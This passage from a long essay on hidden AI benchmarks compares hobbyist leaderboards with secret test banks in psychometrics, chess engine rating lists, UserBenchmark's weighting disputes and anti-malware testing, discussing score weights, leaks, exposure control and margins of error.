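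For hobbyists, Bansal and Maini's experiment matters most when a model judges style. Kubi's judge only checks replies against a known answer, which leaves little room for taste. A hobbyist who asked the same Gemini model to choose the better of two stories would have more reason to worry that it favoured models trained on Gemini's writing. A second judge from another company would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of judge, but, as in the experiment, it wouldn't show which judge to believe.

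### Adding up the scores

Suppose model A scores 80 for knowledge and 40 for willingness, and model B scores 65 and 60. The evaluator has marked everything correctly and only has to combine the two scores.

| Weight on knowledge / willingness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 68 | 63.5 |
| 50% / 50% | 60 | 62.5 |
| 40% / 60% | 56 | 62 |

Model A leads if knowledge counts for more than about 57% of the total score, and model B leads if it counts for less. More testing can't settle which should rank first, because that depends on what the reader needs. Someone who rarely asks sensitive questions would probably be better off with A. People argued about weights before AI leaderboards existed. UserBenchmark, a site that ranks computer parts, has faced many complaints about the weights it uses.

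Giving scores equal weights doesn't give them equal influence on the ranking. If the models on a leaderboard differ widely in willingness and only slightly in knowledge, willingness will largely decide the ranking. For example, if the standard deviations were 20 points for willingness and 5 for knowledge, and the two scores were uncorrelated, willingness would account for 94% of the variance in an equally weighted total.

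An evaluator can also count the same thing twice by accident. In *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, Hampetiudo asked for a ranking that averaged the three main scores of the older UGI Leaderboard. DontPlanToEnd pointed out that the willingness and intelligence scores already came from subsets of the UGI questions. If all 65 UGI questions counted equally and 11 of them also made up the willingness score, the average would have given each of those 11 about seven times the weight of a question used only in the UGI score.

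darkc0de's index, which multiplies a weighted sum of three scores by willingness, takes a stronger position than its weights suggest. Under this formula, a model that is half as willing as another needs twice the score on everything else to draw level. The formula also probably counts willingness twice, since a model that refuses to share what it knows should already have a lower UGI score. This suits darkc0de, who wants models that are above all "OBEDIENT to the user".

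### Is a personal viewpoint a flaw?

A test that reflects one person's taste can be more useful than a neutral one to people who share that taste. Someone who has agreed with a film critic about twenty films learns more from that critic's opinion of the next one than from the average opinion of thousands of strangers. Similarly, a novelist who likes the stories that DontPlanToEnd rated highly would have learned something from the old writing scores.

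Personal tests also cover things that large institutions may neglect. In *Are We Benchmarking the Wrong Thing?*, a 2026 forum thread, the makers of a humour leaderboard asked whether making people smile deserved a benchmark. A commenter replied that probably no target is wrong, and that evaluation becomes more valuable with a greater variety of scores. This seems right as long as the makers say what they measure. A humour score would be misleading if it were called "social intelligence".

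Readers can use a test about values without sharing the evaluator's values. TrackingAI's creator built the site so that anyone could see the political opinions and biases of AI chatbots. In *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT*, Belshaw describes looking at a similar chart in 2026. He considers himself a left libertarian and found that ChatGPT came closest to his views, but he refuses to use OpenAI's products because he thinks the company is "morally bankrupt".

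Institutional tests contain value judgements too. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an index based on the EU's AI Act, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and the organisation's own evaluation protocols. It gives four dimensions equal weight and awards an A for 80 points or more. Someone who dislikes European regulation might reject the basis of the index, and even a supporter could question the equal weighting. EKI, the Estonian language institute, uses an unweighted average of several tests as its overall score, so resistance to propaganda counts as much as knowledge of idioms or trivia. An Estonian public body has good reasons to care about propaganda, but a translator might want idioms to count for more.

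Institutions can, however, draw on more people than a hobbyist can. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, collected opinions of leading models from over 20,000 people in 22 demographic groups to show "why and for whom" one model is better than another. A survey of that size can rank the models separately for older and younger people, in case their preferences differ. A hobbyist who rates every story alone has only one ranking and can't tell how many people would agree with it.

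The defence of personal tests also depends on readers knowing what the evaluator's tastes are. DontPlanToEnd did better than many professionals at this by explaining how the old intelligence and writing scores worked. Readers who dislike the weights can also change them, as darkc0de did. But a reader who suspects that the questions on political controversies are mostly about American disputes can't check or correct for that without seeing them.

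## What does the history of secret test banks in psychometrics show?

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, dealt with secret questions long before AI evaluators did. The big testing organisations keep their questions secret but publish a great deal about them, and lawmakers and rivals have sometimes pushed them to disclose more. A few individuals have also written and scored difficult IQ tests on their own, and their problems look much like those of hobbyist AI evaluators.

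### What the College Board publishes about the SAT

The College Board keeps live SAT questions secret mainly because a candidate who had seen them would have an unfair advantage. Test makers also reuse some questions to compare one version of a test with another. If this year's candidates do better than last year's on the repeated questions, the test makers can conclude that this year's group is stronger, but only if the questions haven't leaked.

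The College Board publishes detailed specifications of what each part of the test covers and explains why it chose those skills. Its studies of college grades cover different demographic groups. Truong and colleagues add that outside psychometricians monitor the questions and that a service called ACES supports independent checks of the scores' validity.

Makers of professional tests usually publish norms and reliability figures too. Norms show how a score compares with other people's. Reliability measures how consistent scores are across versions of a test, and readers can use it to calculate a margin of error. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and a reliability of 0.91, the standard error of one person's score is 100 × √(1 − 0.91), or 30 points.

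Readers can use all of this without seeing any question still in use. A hobbyist who has tested 50 models could roughly estimate reliability, for example by checking how well scores on odd-numbered questions match scores on even-numbered ones. Validity is much harder to estimate, because the hobbyist would need an independent record of how well the models did at real work.

Statistical analysis can miss a bad test question. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, studied a mathematics question with a wrong answer key on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. Almost 830,000 people had answered it, but Wainer found that a detailed analysis of their answers would not have revealed the mistake. Such an analysis mostly checks whether people who do well on the rest of the test also choose the official answer. If many strong candidates make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, the question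 looks fine, and someone has to read it and solve it correctly to find the error.

### New York's truth-in-testing law

In 1979 New York passed a law that let candidates get a copy of the test questions, their own answers and the correct ones. Test makers also had to give the state their tests, along with any studies of validity and fairness. Education Week (1990) described the law as the only one of its kind in the country and credited it to lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups.

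The Association of American Medical Colleges challenged the law almost immediately, in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Carey* (1980). It won a temporary injunction, so it never had to comply for its medical school admission test, the MCAT. The College Board and the makers of the ACT, the other main college admission test, instead adopted nationwide disclosure policies, according to Education Week (1991).

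In January 1990 a federal judge ruled that New York's test disclosure rules conflicted with copyright law. His injunction covered only the MCAT, but three months later the College Board and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops and runs many American tests, asked a court to let them give some exams in New York without disclosure (Walsh, 1990, *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law*). An appeals court overturned the January ruling in 1991, but the makers of the business school admission test still sought their own injunction in *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Cuomo*.

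FairTest, which campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, thought the copyright argument was weak. In *Exam Makers Sue To Dismantle Truth-In-Testing*, it pointed out that test makers had earned millions of dollars by selling collections of disclosed exams. It also said that students, journalists and independent experts had used the disclosed material to challenge tests for bias and inaccuracy.

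New York's current law is a compromise. *Disclosure of Test Contents* (2023), part of the state's Education Law, requires test makers to file the questions, the acceptable answers and the rules for converting raw marks into scores within 30 days of releasing results. But the text on the New York State Senate's website lets them withhold versions of a test given to no more than 5% of expected candidates or 5,000 people a year, whichever is less. The 2019 text also allows longer gaps between disclosures for some tests. The gap is three years if at least 40,000 New Yorkers take the test annually, five years for 5,000 to 40,000, and eight years for fewer than 5,000. The MCAT has its own four-year rule.

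The longer gaps for small tests make sense, because every disclosed question needs a replacement and fewer candidates share the cost. A hobbyist test has no paying candidates, yet Kubi publishes and replaces about a tenth of the test each month, which is remarkably open by this standard.

### A test for the psychologist but not the union

A test maker can also let one trusted person read the questions without publishing them. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the main issue before the U.S. Supreme Court was whether that was enough. The case began as a dispute over promotions at a power company. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, the company had six openings in 1971 for a job maintaining the instruments at its plant in Monroe, Michigan. Ten employees in the union's unit there applied, but none reached the pass mark on an aptitude test, and the company filled the jobs with other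 people. The union filed a grievance and asked to see the test.

The company gave the union its validity studies, a consultant's report on the testing programme, the scoring procedures and the applicants' scores without their names. Its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that it had also supplied 146 sample questions similar to the real ones. The company refused to hand over the test and the answer sheets, but offered to show them to an industrial psychologist of the union's choice. The union rejected the offer, saying it shouldn't have to "employ an outsider" for ordinary grievance work.

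The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, ordered the company to give the test directly to the union, with restrictions on how the union could use it. The Supreme Court rejected that order five to four. It doubted that a court could punish the union for breaking the restrictions and noted that nobody would be accountable for "inadvertent leaks". A dissenting Board member had already objected that the union had "no professional obligation" to keep the test secret, and a judge quoted that objection in the Sixth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. The Detroit Edison Company*. The company's psychologists, by contrast, considered themselves bound by their profession's ethics.

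The decision gives only limited support to secrecy. The Court said the duty to disclose depends on the circumstances, and the company had good evidence that its test worked. It had given the test to people already doing the job and found that their scores correlated significantly with their supervisors' ratings. It had also disclosed almost everything except the questions and the names. A hobbyist who publishes only a ranking has a much weaker case for secrecy.

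The union had a reasonable complaint too. A test can predict job performance fairly well on average and still contain some unfair questions or marking errors, and the union couldn't look for them itself. The psychologist could have, so the union probably should have accepted the offer.

### How Kaplan memorised the GRE

In 1993, ETS introduced a computerised version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school admission test. ETS offered the paper version on four dates a year, with new questions each time. The computer version was available almost every day and used questions from a bank that ETS didn't completely change between sessions.

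In late 1994 Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent about 20 employees to take the computerised GRE once each and remember what they could. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), they collected 70% to 80% of the questions within a few weeks. Kaplan's GRE director said they had no plan for who should remember what, because he wanted to see what a group of friends could do just by talking to each other.

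ETS suspended the test for a week to improve its security and sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. In December its president called Kaplan's findings a cause for concern, but two months later a spokesman said there was "no chance" that students could have cheated by memorising questions (*ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1995). The president later admitted in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given another candidate a substantial advantage, according to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* notes that two ETS researchers had foreseen the problem before the computerised test started.

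Kaplan had a financial motive to criticise ETS's computerised tests. ETS's president pointed out that coaching companies would make less money from them, since they could no longer teach large classes before a few fixed dates. Kaplan also hired a public relations firm to publicise its success. In January 1998 it agreed to pay ETS $150,000 and not to memorise and reproduce the questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*). But the judge said Kaplan had proved that some questions came up often enough to make cheating possible. Kaplan was right about the leak despite its motive, and the same could be true of an AI evaluator who criticises a rival.

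ETS added questions and created more banks, but The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* reports that GRE questions later began to appear on websites in Asia. ETS spent four years and $12 million on a redesign and then dropped it because it couldn't provide enough seats for candidates.

### How exposure control works

After Kaplan's experiment, ETS promised to show each question to a smaller share of candidates. Psychometricians call this exposure control.

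Suppose a computerised test gives each candidate 60 questions from a bank of 400. If it uses the bank evenly, each question goes to 15% of candidates. If 20 people take the test to copy it, and each remembers half of the questions they see, each has a 7.5% chance of copying a given question. The chance that all 20 miss it is 0.925^20, or 21%. Together they would collect 79% of the bank, about the same share as Kaplan's staff collected.

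But a computerised test like the GRE doesn't use its bank evenly. It is adaptive, meaning it gives harder questions to people who answer correctly and easier ones to those who don't. It tends to pick the questions that reveal most about a candidate's level, and some reveal much more than others. Suppose the 100 questions it picks most often each go to 45% of candidates, and the other 300 each go to 5%. Candidates still get 60 questions on average.

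A cap can limit this. When the computer selects a frequently used question, it sometimes gives the next-best one instead, with a probability set to keep every question's exposure at or below 20%. The table assumes the same 20 memorisers throughout.

| Design | Share of the bank collected | Share of the next candidate's test already known |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, used evenly | 79% | 79% |
| 400 questions, with 100 favourites | 55% | 84% |
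| 400 questions, capped at 20% exposure | 78% | 79% |
| 1,600 questions, used evenly | 32% | 32% |

With 100 favourites, the memorisers collect only about half of the bank, but these are the questions the next candidate is likely to see. The cap helps only slightly, and it makes the test less precise because the computer can't always use the best questions. Quadrupling the bank helps far more, but it requires writing and trying out 1,200 extra questions.

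Hobbyist AI tests are much more exposed than this. An evaluator with 200 questions normally sends all of them to every model, so the exposure rate is 100%. A company that keeps its logs then has every question, and gets more of the bank from one run than Kaplan's 20 people got in weeks. The evaluator could draw 50 questions at random for each model, but a company with eight models on the leaderboard would still receive about 90% of the bank. The margins of error would also double, and readers could no longer compare two models on the same questions.

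### IQ tests by one person

Independent specialists also review commercial tests and the evidence behind them in the Mental Measurements Yearbook, which Oscar Buros started in 1938. Hobbyist AI tests have no equivalent, although at least one hobbyist's IQ test received a similar review.

Ronald Hoeflin designed the Mega Test to identify people with an IQ so high that only one person in a million reaches it. The science magazine Omni printed it in April 1985. *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?* (Redvaldsen, 2020) reports that it had 48 questions, half of them verbal analogies and the rest spatial or numerical problems. Readers worked at home without a time limit, could use dictionaries and calculators, and mailed their answers to Hoeflin. Because the questions were published, only the answer key was secret.

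Roger Carlson reviewed the test in 1991 for *Test Critiques*, another series of expert reviews. He found Hoeflin's approach inventive but accused him of "overinterpreting the weak data of a self-selected sample". The Mega Society, a club that Hoeflin founded for people at the one-in-a-million level, prints this criticism on its website. It also cites a committee of the Prometheus Society, a similar club. The committee's ten members, four of them psychologists, concluded that the test could identify people at that level.

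The disagreement is mostly about the norms. About 3,200 Omni readers sent in answers. They had chosen to spend days or weeks on hard puzzles, so they were far from a random sample of the public. To convert their marks into IQs, Hoeflin relied on the scores they reported from other tests. He couldn't check these, and people with disappointing scores may have been less willing to report them.

Mega Test scores correlated at 0.374 with scores on the Stanford–Binet, a standard IQ test, and at only 0.137 with scores on another, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Redvaldsen considers this a serious limitation. But almost everyone in the sample had a high IQ, and correlations tend to be lower when people's scores are so similar. The samples were also tiny. In the 25 pairs of Wechsler and Mega scores that Redvaldsen prints, the correlation is about 0.21, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2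 to 0.56. These figures are very weak evidence on whether the two tests measure the same thing.

The top of the scale was even less certain. Redvaldsen's estimates imply that the 1,566 readers with average or above-average scores on the test included about 0.2 people at the one-in-a-million level, so the sample probably contained nobody the test was meant to find. In *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming*, Hoeflin (1998) wrote that he calculated the norms up to 39 correct answers by comparing them with 222 reported SAT scores. He had to extrapolate above that, and he acknowledged that people disagreed about how to do it.

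The pass mark for the Mega Society therefore kept changing. Omni put the one-in-a-million level at 42 correct answers. Two years later, Hoeflin (1987) published his fourth set of norms. By early 1998 the level was 43, and he was inclined to move it back to 46. John Sununu, who became White House chief of staff, scored 44, which met the one-in-a-million level in some years but not in others. Miyaguchi's website *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* gives Sununu's IQ as 180 on Hoeflin's sixth set of norms, while Redvaldsen's norms would put it at about 167 to 169.

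Redvaldsen thinks Hoeflin's scores are generally too generous, by five points for 20 correct answers and eleven for 40. He still believes the Mega Test can reach the one-in-a-million level, at 46 or more correct answers. This seems optimistic, since none of the Omni readers scored above 45 and his method assumes that their IQs above the average follow a normal curve.

Hoeflin's next test, the Titan Test, was meant to be harder, but Redvaldsen found that its top scores indicated a lower IQ than the Mega Test's. Only 391 readers tried it, and they may have been an unusually able group. The questions may also have been too alike. Five asked for the probability that ants walking along the edges of a solid would avoid each other, with a different solid each time, so someone who solved one had a good chance of solving the others.

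Hoeflin had less data for his later tests. The Mega Society's *Ultra Test Results* describes norms for his Ultra Test based on 33 people, who had reported 79 scores from other tests between them, so some people must have counted several times. A member admitted in the Mega Society's journal that no reputable psychometrics journal would publish an analysis of the society's tests.

AI evaluators rarely need norms like these, because most only rank models against each other. But those who compare models with people face the same difficulty. SimpleBench's human baseline came from nine participants, far fewer than Hoeflin had.

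### When the answers got out

The Mega Test lasted less than ten years before people began to share the answers. The Mega Society no longer accepts scores from after 31 December 1994, but nobody knows exactly when the test became unreliable. Langdon wrote in *Arguments on the Business Before the Society* that this cutoff was "approximately right" and easy to remember. It excludes honest people who took the test in 1995 but not anyone who cheated in 1993.

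Around 2001, Cole claimed in *How to Protect High-Range Tests* that half of the answers to the Mega and Titan Tests were easy to find online. Wooten, in *A Letter from Glen Wooten*, suspected that Cole was exaggerating. In 2005, a Usenet user called gregw... posted *Answers to the Titan Test (a phoney IQ test)*, which covered 19 of the 48 questions. gregw... had worked out most of the answers in an afternoon four years earlier and wanted to embarrass members of high-IQ clubs. One answer wrongly gave the probability that four ants on a tetrahedron would avoid each other as 1/27. Other users made the leaked answer key more accurate by correcting this to 2/27 within a day, since 6 of the 81 possible combinations of moves work.

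The Mega Society had already suspended the Titan Test once, but was using it again by 2004 and didn't retire it until 2020, 15 years after the post. It had few alternatives because few people write tests of this kind. An AI evaluator who has spent months writing questions will be similarly tempted to keep using them after a suspected leak.

Reusing questions also spreads the damage from a leak to other tests. Hoeflin built another test, the Power Test, partly from the best problems in the Mega and Titan Tests. Langdon (1998), in *Admission Tests*, advised him to discard every question known to have leaked and publish a new version. The Mega Society now accepts the Power Test for admission.

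Cole considered copying the College Board's approach, which gave each candidate a different selection from thousands of questions. He decided a small group couldn't do it, because the College Board could pay hundreds of question writers and try the questions out on thousands of people. He proposed writing a program instead. In one Mega question, candidates saw three positions from an unknown game and had to work out the fourth, and a computer could produce endless variations by changing the game's rules. Members later worked on an online test that would never repeat a question, but the tests the society added more recently are Hoeflin's.

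Secrecy also made it possible to cheat by retaking a test. One man scored 42 on the Mega Test, then 47 on a second attempt under a pseudonym. Miyaguchi reports that Hoeflin now allows only one attempt, although this seems hard to enforce by post.

### How models differ from human candidates

AI evaluators have an advantage over Hoeflin because they run the models themselves instead of relying on self-reported scores. They know which model answered, what tools it had and how many attempts it made. They can also rerun an old downloadable model years later. If questions leaked in 2026, a model from 2025 can't have trained on the leaked copies, so its results remain useful. The Mega Society had no comparable way to sort honest scores from dishonest ones.

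Keeping the questions secret from the companies whose models are being tested is much harder, because a model's provider may store every question it receives. After its first run, a private AI test is therefore in roughly the same position as the Mega Test, since outsiders have the questions and only the answer key is still secret. The Mega Test remained usable for years under those conditions because most of its readers wanted to solve the puzzles themselves, but an AI company can pay for the answers.

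Human testing also has rules that AI evaluators lack. Maxim and Cole (1997) describe how a California agency in the 1990s got Langdon, who had written his own IQ test, to agree to stop giving such tests without a licence. Langdon thought this violated the right of high-IQ clubs to choose their members. No one needs a licence to test a chatbot, and the case for requiring one is weaker, since a model can't lose a job or a university place because of a low score.

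For the same reason, a model has no personal claim to see its marked paper. New York gave that right to candidates because a wrong answer key could affect their futures, and Detroit Edison's psychologists went through the questions with any examinee who asked. A model's developer may still want to see the marked answers because it suspects a mistake, and it has more reason than anyone else to look for one. But it could use the questions and answers to train its next model. The evaluator can prevent this by replacing the questions before showing the developer the marked answers, as New York does when it requires disclosure after an exam, although writing replacements is difficult for someone working alone.

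## What happened with earlier rankings run by enthusiasts?

Hobbyists were ranking commercial products long before they ranked AI models. Unlike the people who wrote high-range IQ tests, they had to deal with companies that wanted a good result. Volunteers have rated chess programs since the 1980s and publish almost all of their methods. The computer-parts site UserBenchmark also showed its data and weights, but many enthusiasts stopped trusting it. Anti-malware testers are mostly professionals, but like hobbyist AI evaluators, they keep their test material secret before testing.

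### Chess computers in Swedish homes

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) published its first public rating list in 1984 in its magazine, PLY. In a 1995 Q&A, SSDF explained that members tested the programs at home on their own computers, usually in matches of 20 games. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played over 40,000 games.

Readers couldn't watch these games, so a tester could have made up results. SSDF accepted results only from members and turned away anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. Testers had to keep written records, and the person who managed the list phoned them every few weeks. SSDF still called trust "a question of confidence". Several people usually tested the same program, which was a better safeguard because a member whose results differed sharply from everyone else's would attract attention. SSDF admitted that someone could get false results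 onto the list, but not on a large scale.

Companies still had some influence because SSDF relied on them for free copies of their programs. Testing of Fritz 3.0 started late because Chessbase was slow to send it and SSDF couldn't afford the ten or so copies it needed. SSDF also had no TASC R30, an expensive chess computer, because nobody would lend it one. A company could delay a rating, much as an AI company can refuse a hobbyist early access, but it couldn't easily change the result.

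### How games become a rating

A rating depends on a program's share of the points and the strength of its opponents. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. In the common form of the Elo system, a program that scores a share p against opponents with an average rating of R has a rating of

R + 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p))

A program that scores 12 points in 20 games against opponents averaging 2400 has a p of 0.6. The formula puts it 70 points above them, at 2470. If n is the number of games, the 95% margin of error is roughly

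340/√(n × p × (1 − p))

The margin for those 20 games is about 155 points either way, so the rating provides very little information. If the share of points were the same over 2,000 games, the margin would fall to about 16. This calculation treats every game as a win or a loss, and draws make the true margin somewhat smaller.

SSDF printed 95% margins of error next to its ratings and explained them well. It told readers that about three ratings in a list of 60 would fall outside their margins, and that nobody knew which three. But it was too pessimistic in one example, where it suggested that two equally strong programs could easily finish a 40-game match at 28–12. A result that lopsided would happen less than 2% of the time.

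Some early ratings were badly wrong. In 1989 the chess computer Mephisto Polgar was rated 2057, plus or minus 57 points, after 94 games. After 1,693 games its rating was 1973, 27 points below the bottom of the original range.

Readers suspected that new programs generally started too high. SSDF checked 28 recent entrants and found that half had gained points and half had lost them. Most of those that lost points had started with high ratings, which SSDF regarded as "pure chance". But this pattern is predictable, because the programs at the top of a new list are more likely to have been lucky, and their ratings tend to fall as they play more games. A model that enters an AI leaderboard in first place after a single run may also be rated too high.

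### Tuned openings and rival lists

Chess programs usually come with an opening book, a store of prepared moves for the start of the game. Some programmers tuned theirs to beat particular rivals, which raised a program's rating without making it better at chess in general. SSDF disliked these "killer libraries" but didn't ban them. It had new programs play a wide range of opponents, including old ones that members kept in their closets. Programmers probably couldn't get hold of these, so the old programs worked rather like a private set of questions.

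The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which volunteers started in 2005, set stricter rules than SSDF. Under CCRL's published conditions, testers switch off each program's own opening book, give both sides the same general book, limited to 12 moves, and stop programs from learning between games. SSDF continued to let programs use their own books. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports that testers did this for the program Wasp. A program with an excellent book could therefore do better on SSDF's list than on CCRL's, even if neither group made a mistake.

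CCRL's testers also own different computers, and programs can look further ahead on faster ones. The testers correct for this by running the same benchmark program on each machine and adjusting the time per move. Under the original rules, a machine that took 48 seconds on the benchmark got 40 minutes for 40 moves, and one that took 55 seconds got 46 minutes. When a reader objected to the variety of opening books, an organiser replied that a large team would struggle to agree on a single book.

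An older CCRL update offered all the games for download, sorted by program, month or opening. Anyone with those files can check the results by recalculating the ratings or looking for a tester whose results seem odd. In another CCRL discussion, a reader asked why one list still showed an older version of the program Texel when the newer one had a higher rating. A former tester explained that the list automatically showed the version with better results against common opponents, and that more games might change which version appeared.

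A small group can do this. In December 2025, Banks named six active testers in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (13th December)*. Two people had run the 799,676 games behind one of the lists, which covers a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. Torch v4 led it with 4090 points and Stockfish 17.1 had 4081, each with a margin of 10, so the list doesn't show which is stronger. Torch had scored 63.8% in 5,112 games, for which the rough formula above also gives a margin of 10.

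Banks advised readers to compare the many other lists. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* describes several independent ones, including the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), which Heinz van Kempen founded in 2005. By February 2026, CEGT's main list covered 2,097,935 games (Schüle, 2026, *CEGT*). Readers can compare the order of the programs and the gaps between them across lists, but the ratings themselves aren't directly comparable because each list has its own starting level. SSDF set its level with several hundred games against Swedish players, and estimated that American ratings ran about 150 points higher.

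### UserBenchmark changes its weights

UserBenchmark asks visitors to run a test program on their own computers and upload the results, which it combines into one speed score for each processor. A processor has several cores, which can work on different tasks at once. In 2019, the score combined speed on one core, on four cores and on many.

In July 2019, shortly after AMD launched its Ryzen 3000 processors, UserBenchmark cut the weight of many-core performance in its CPU ranking from 10% to 2%. TechSpot and May's *UserBenchmark Updates CPU Ranking By Lowering Multi Core Importance* both give the earlier weights as 30% for one core, 60% for four and 10% for many. Tom's Hardware's *Userbenchmark Responds to Criticism Over Score Weighing Revisions* (2019) gives 40%, 50% and 10%. Forum users in *Ryzen 3000* posted an archived copy of the site's explanation that supports the first set of figures.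 They also found that the many-core weight had been 20% in January 2017.

A reader of the Tom's Hardware article compared two processors in UserBenchmark's data. Intel's i7-9700K was 5% faster than AMD's Ryzen 9 3900X on one core and 4% faster on four, but the AMD chip was 101% faster on many cores. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each set of weights to those figures, with the AMD chip fixed at 100.

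| Date of weights | One core | Four cores | Many cores | Intel i7-9700K (Ryzen 9 3900X = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 93.5 |
| June 2017 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 98.9 |
| July 2019 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 103.3 |

The Intel chip moves from clearly behind to slightly ahead even though neither processor changed. Some actual rankings were stranger. Tom's Hardware found that Intel's $120 four-core i3-8100 ranked above Intel's $2,000 18-core i9-9980XE. May noted that an Intel i3-8350K ranked well above AMD's Ryzen 7 2700X despite losing most of the individual tests.

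Forum users accused UserBenchmark of taking bribes from Intel, mainly because both cuts to the many-core weight came around the launch of new AMD processors with many cores. But an honest evaluator might also change the weights then, because new kinds of processor can expose problems in an old formula. The effect on AMD was mixed. UserBenchmark reported that the Ryzen 3600 had risen 13 places, the 3600X 14 and the 3800X seven, while the 3900X had fallen two. AMD's Threadripper chips, which have even more cores, also fell. Intel's 9900K rose from seventh to first for gaming.

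UserBenchmark replied that the old formula had overrated processors with more than eight cores for gaming and desktop use. It pointed out that the underlying results hadn't changed and were still on the site. This was a reasonable defence, but the site undermined it by estimating that its gaming score was accurate to about 8% and that giving more weight to extra cores could probably reduce the error to 5%. By its own estimate, the new formula gave extra cores too little weight. It soon said it expected to add a component for eight cores.

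UserBenchmark also warned of an "organized army of shills", but removed the remark within about a day. It continued to insult its critics, and in April 2020 the moderators of r/hardware, a Reddit forum with over 1.1 million members, banned links to the site. According to Notebookcheck's *UserBenchmark gets banned from major subreddit due to drama generation*, the moderators thought the discussions had no value. Reddit's Intel forum banned the site a day later, so the complaints no longer came only from AMD fans. The AMD forum only restricted it. UserBenchmark has denied that any brand sponsors its testing.

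UserBenchmark kept operating after the bans. In late 2024 it ranked AMD's Ryzen 7 9800X3D 12th, although Tom's Hardware's *UserBenchmark suggests you buy the i5-13600K over the Ryzen 7 9800X3D* reports that the chip was about 33% faster in games than Intel's i9-14900K. UserBenchmark argued that spending more than $200 on a gaming processor is often pointless because the graphics card usually limits performance. That may be good advice for many buyers, but it doesn't explain the chip's position in a ranking by performance. TechSpot reported that ordinary consumers still used the site widely and that its comparisons ranked high in Google's results. Someone who finds the site by searching for a processor may never have heard of the dispute, so its bad reputation among enthusiasts does little to protect them.

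### When vendors dispute the results

Anti-malware testers check whether a product blocks harmful files and whether it wrongly flags harmless ones. They can't publish the harmful files in advance, because a vendor could add each one to its product's list of known threats without making the product better at recognising new ones. AI tests have the same problem, known as contamination, but vendors can usually fix a missed file much faster than an AI company can train a new model.

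Testers and vendors can disagree even about the correct answer. AV-Comparatives (2026) described how antivirus vendors tried to justify false alarms in its tests. Some complained that a harmless program was available only in Chinese, or that it had no option to close it in the system tray. Others cited unrelated software that the same company had distributed many years earlier. AV-Comparatives rejects many of these arguments because applying them consistently would eventually classify almost every clean program as malware.

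Some vendors also argued that a file must be malicious because other companies' products flagged it. AV-Comparatives said it was seeing more of this "copycat behaviour". If products copy one another's detections, their agreement is little evidence that a file is malicious. A hobbyist who checks an answer key by asking five AI models could make a similar mistake, because the models may have learned the same wrong answer from the same websites.

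The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both testers and vendors, has tried to make these tests fairer. eWeek reported that more than 40 security experts, testers and journalists had contributed to its first guidelines. These required testers to confirm that their samples were malicious and to be open about their methods. *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* (Jacob, 2017) says that AMTSO began to develop formal standards and a programme to accredit testers after several more controversies over published tests.

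AMTSO approved its first standard in May 2018. A revised version, *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), specifies what testers and vendors should tell each other, and how, in both public and private tests. Testers can set out their plans in an AMTSO template, as the AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation did in January 2026 with its *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026). A public plan lets vendors object to the method before anyone knows the results, when their objections are less likely to be a reaction to doing badly.

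Vendors belong to AMTSO, so they have a say in the rules for testing their own products. They know those products well and can point out an unfair set-up, but they have less reason to complain about a test that is too easy on everyone. AMTSO says the standard is meant to make testing "fair for vendors, and transparent for businesses and consumers", and vendors are probably better placed to defend that fairness than consumers are to defend the transparency.

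### What hidden AI tests lack

Hobbyist AI evaluators can copy quite a lot from the chess lists. They can publish their settings, print a margin of error next to each score, exclude testers with a commercial interest and answer awkward questions in public. None of this reveals test questions, and some hobbyists already do part of it.

Hobbyists who evaluate AI can't easily copy the way chess programs are tested against each other. In chess, stronger opponents make the test harder, so nobody has to write new questions when the programs improve. The rules of chess also decide who won, while an AI evaluator has to write an answer key and may get it wrong. Chess testers can publish millions of finished games without spoiling the test, because two programs can always play another one. Programmers might prepare for particular openings, but the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) can use different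 ones.

Several people can also run the same chess test much more easily than the same hidden AI test. SSDF could compare its testers' results because many of them had the same programs, and readers can compare SSDF's results with those of CCRL and CEGT. A hobbyist who shared a hidden AI test with five other people could make similar comparisons, but any of the five might leak the questions. Comparing different hobbyists' AI tests is a weaker check, since the tests usually measure different skills.

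UserBenchmark's critics could also see the results for each part of the score, look up the old weights and work out why the ranking had changed. Readers of a hidden test may not have that information. If a hobbyist published only a total score and quietly changed the weights behind it, readers might think the models themselves had got better or worse.

oobabooga's quantization test is closer to a chess list than most private AI tests are, since it needs no handwritten answer key, but nobody else can repeat it exactly without the unreleased text.

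## What can an evaluator disclose or have audited without publishing the test?

An evaluator who keeps the questions hidden can still let readers check a good deal, though less than the chess testers, who publish almost everything. The quickest measures take an afternoon, while the hardest need an AI company's cooperation. Most measures settle only one narrow doubt.

An imaginary hobbyist tests models on 64 hidden questions about recipes. Some require the model to scale quantities, some require it to suggest a substitute for a missing ingredient, and some include a step that would make people ill.

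### Statements and numbers

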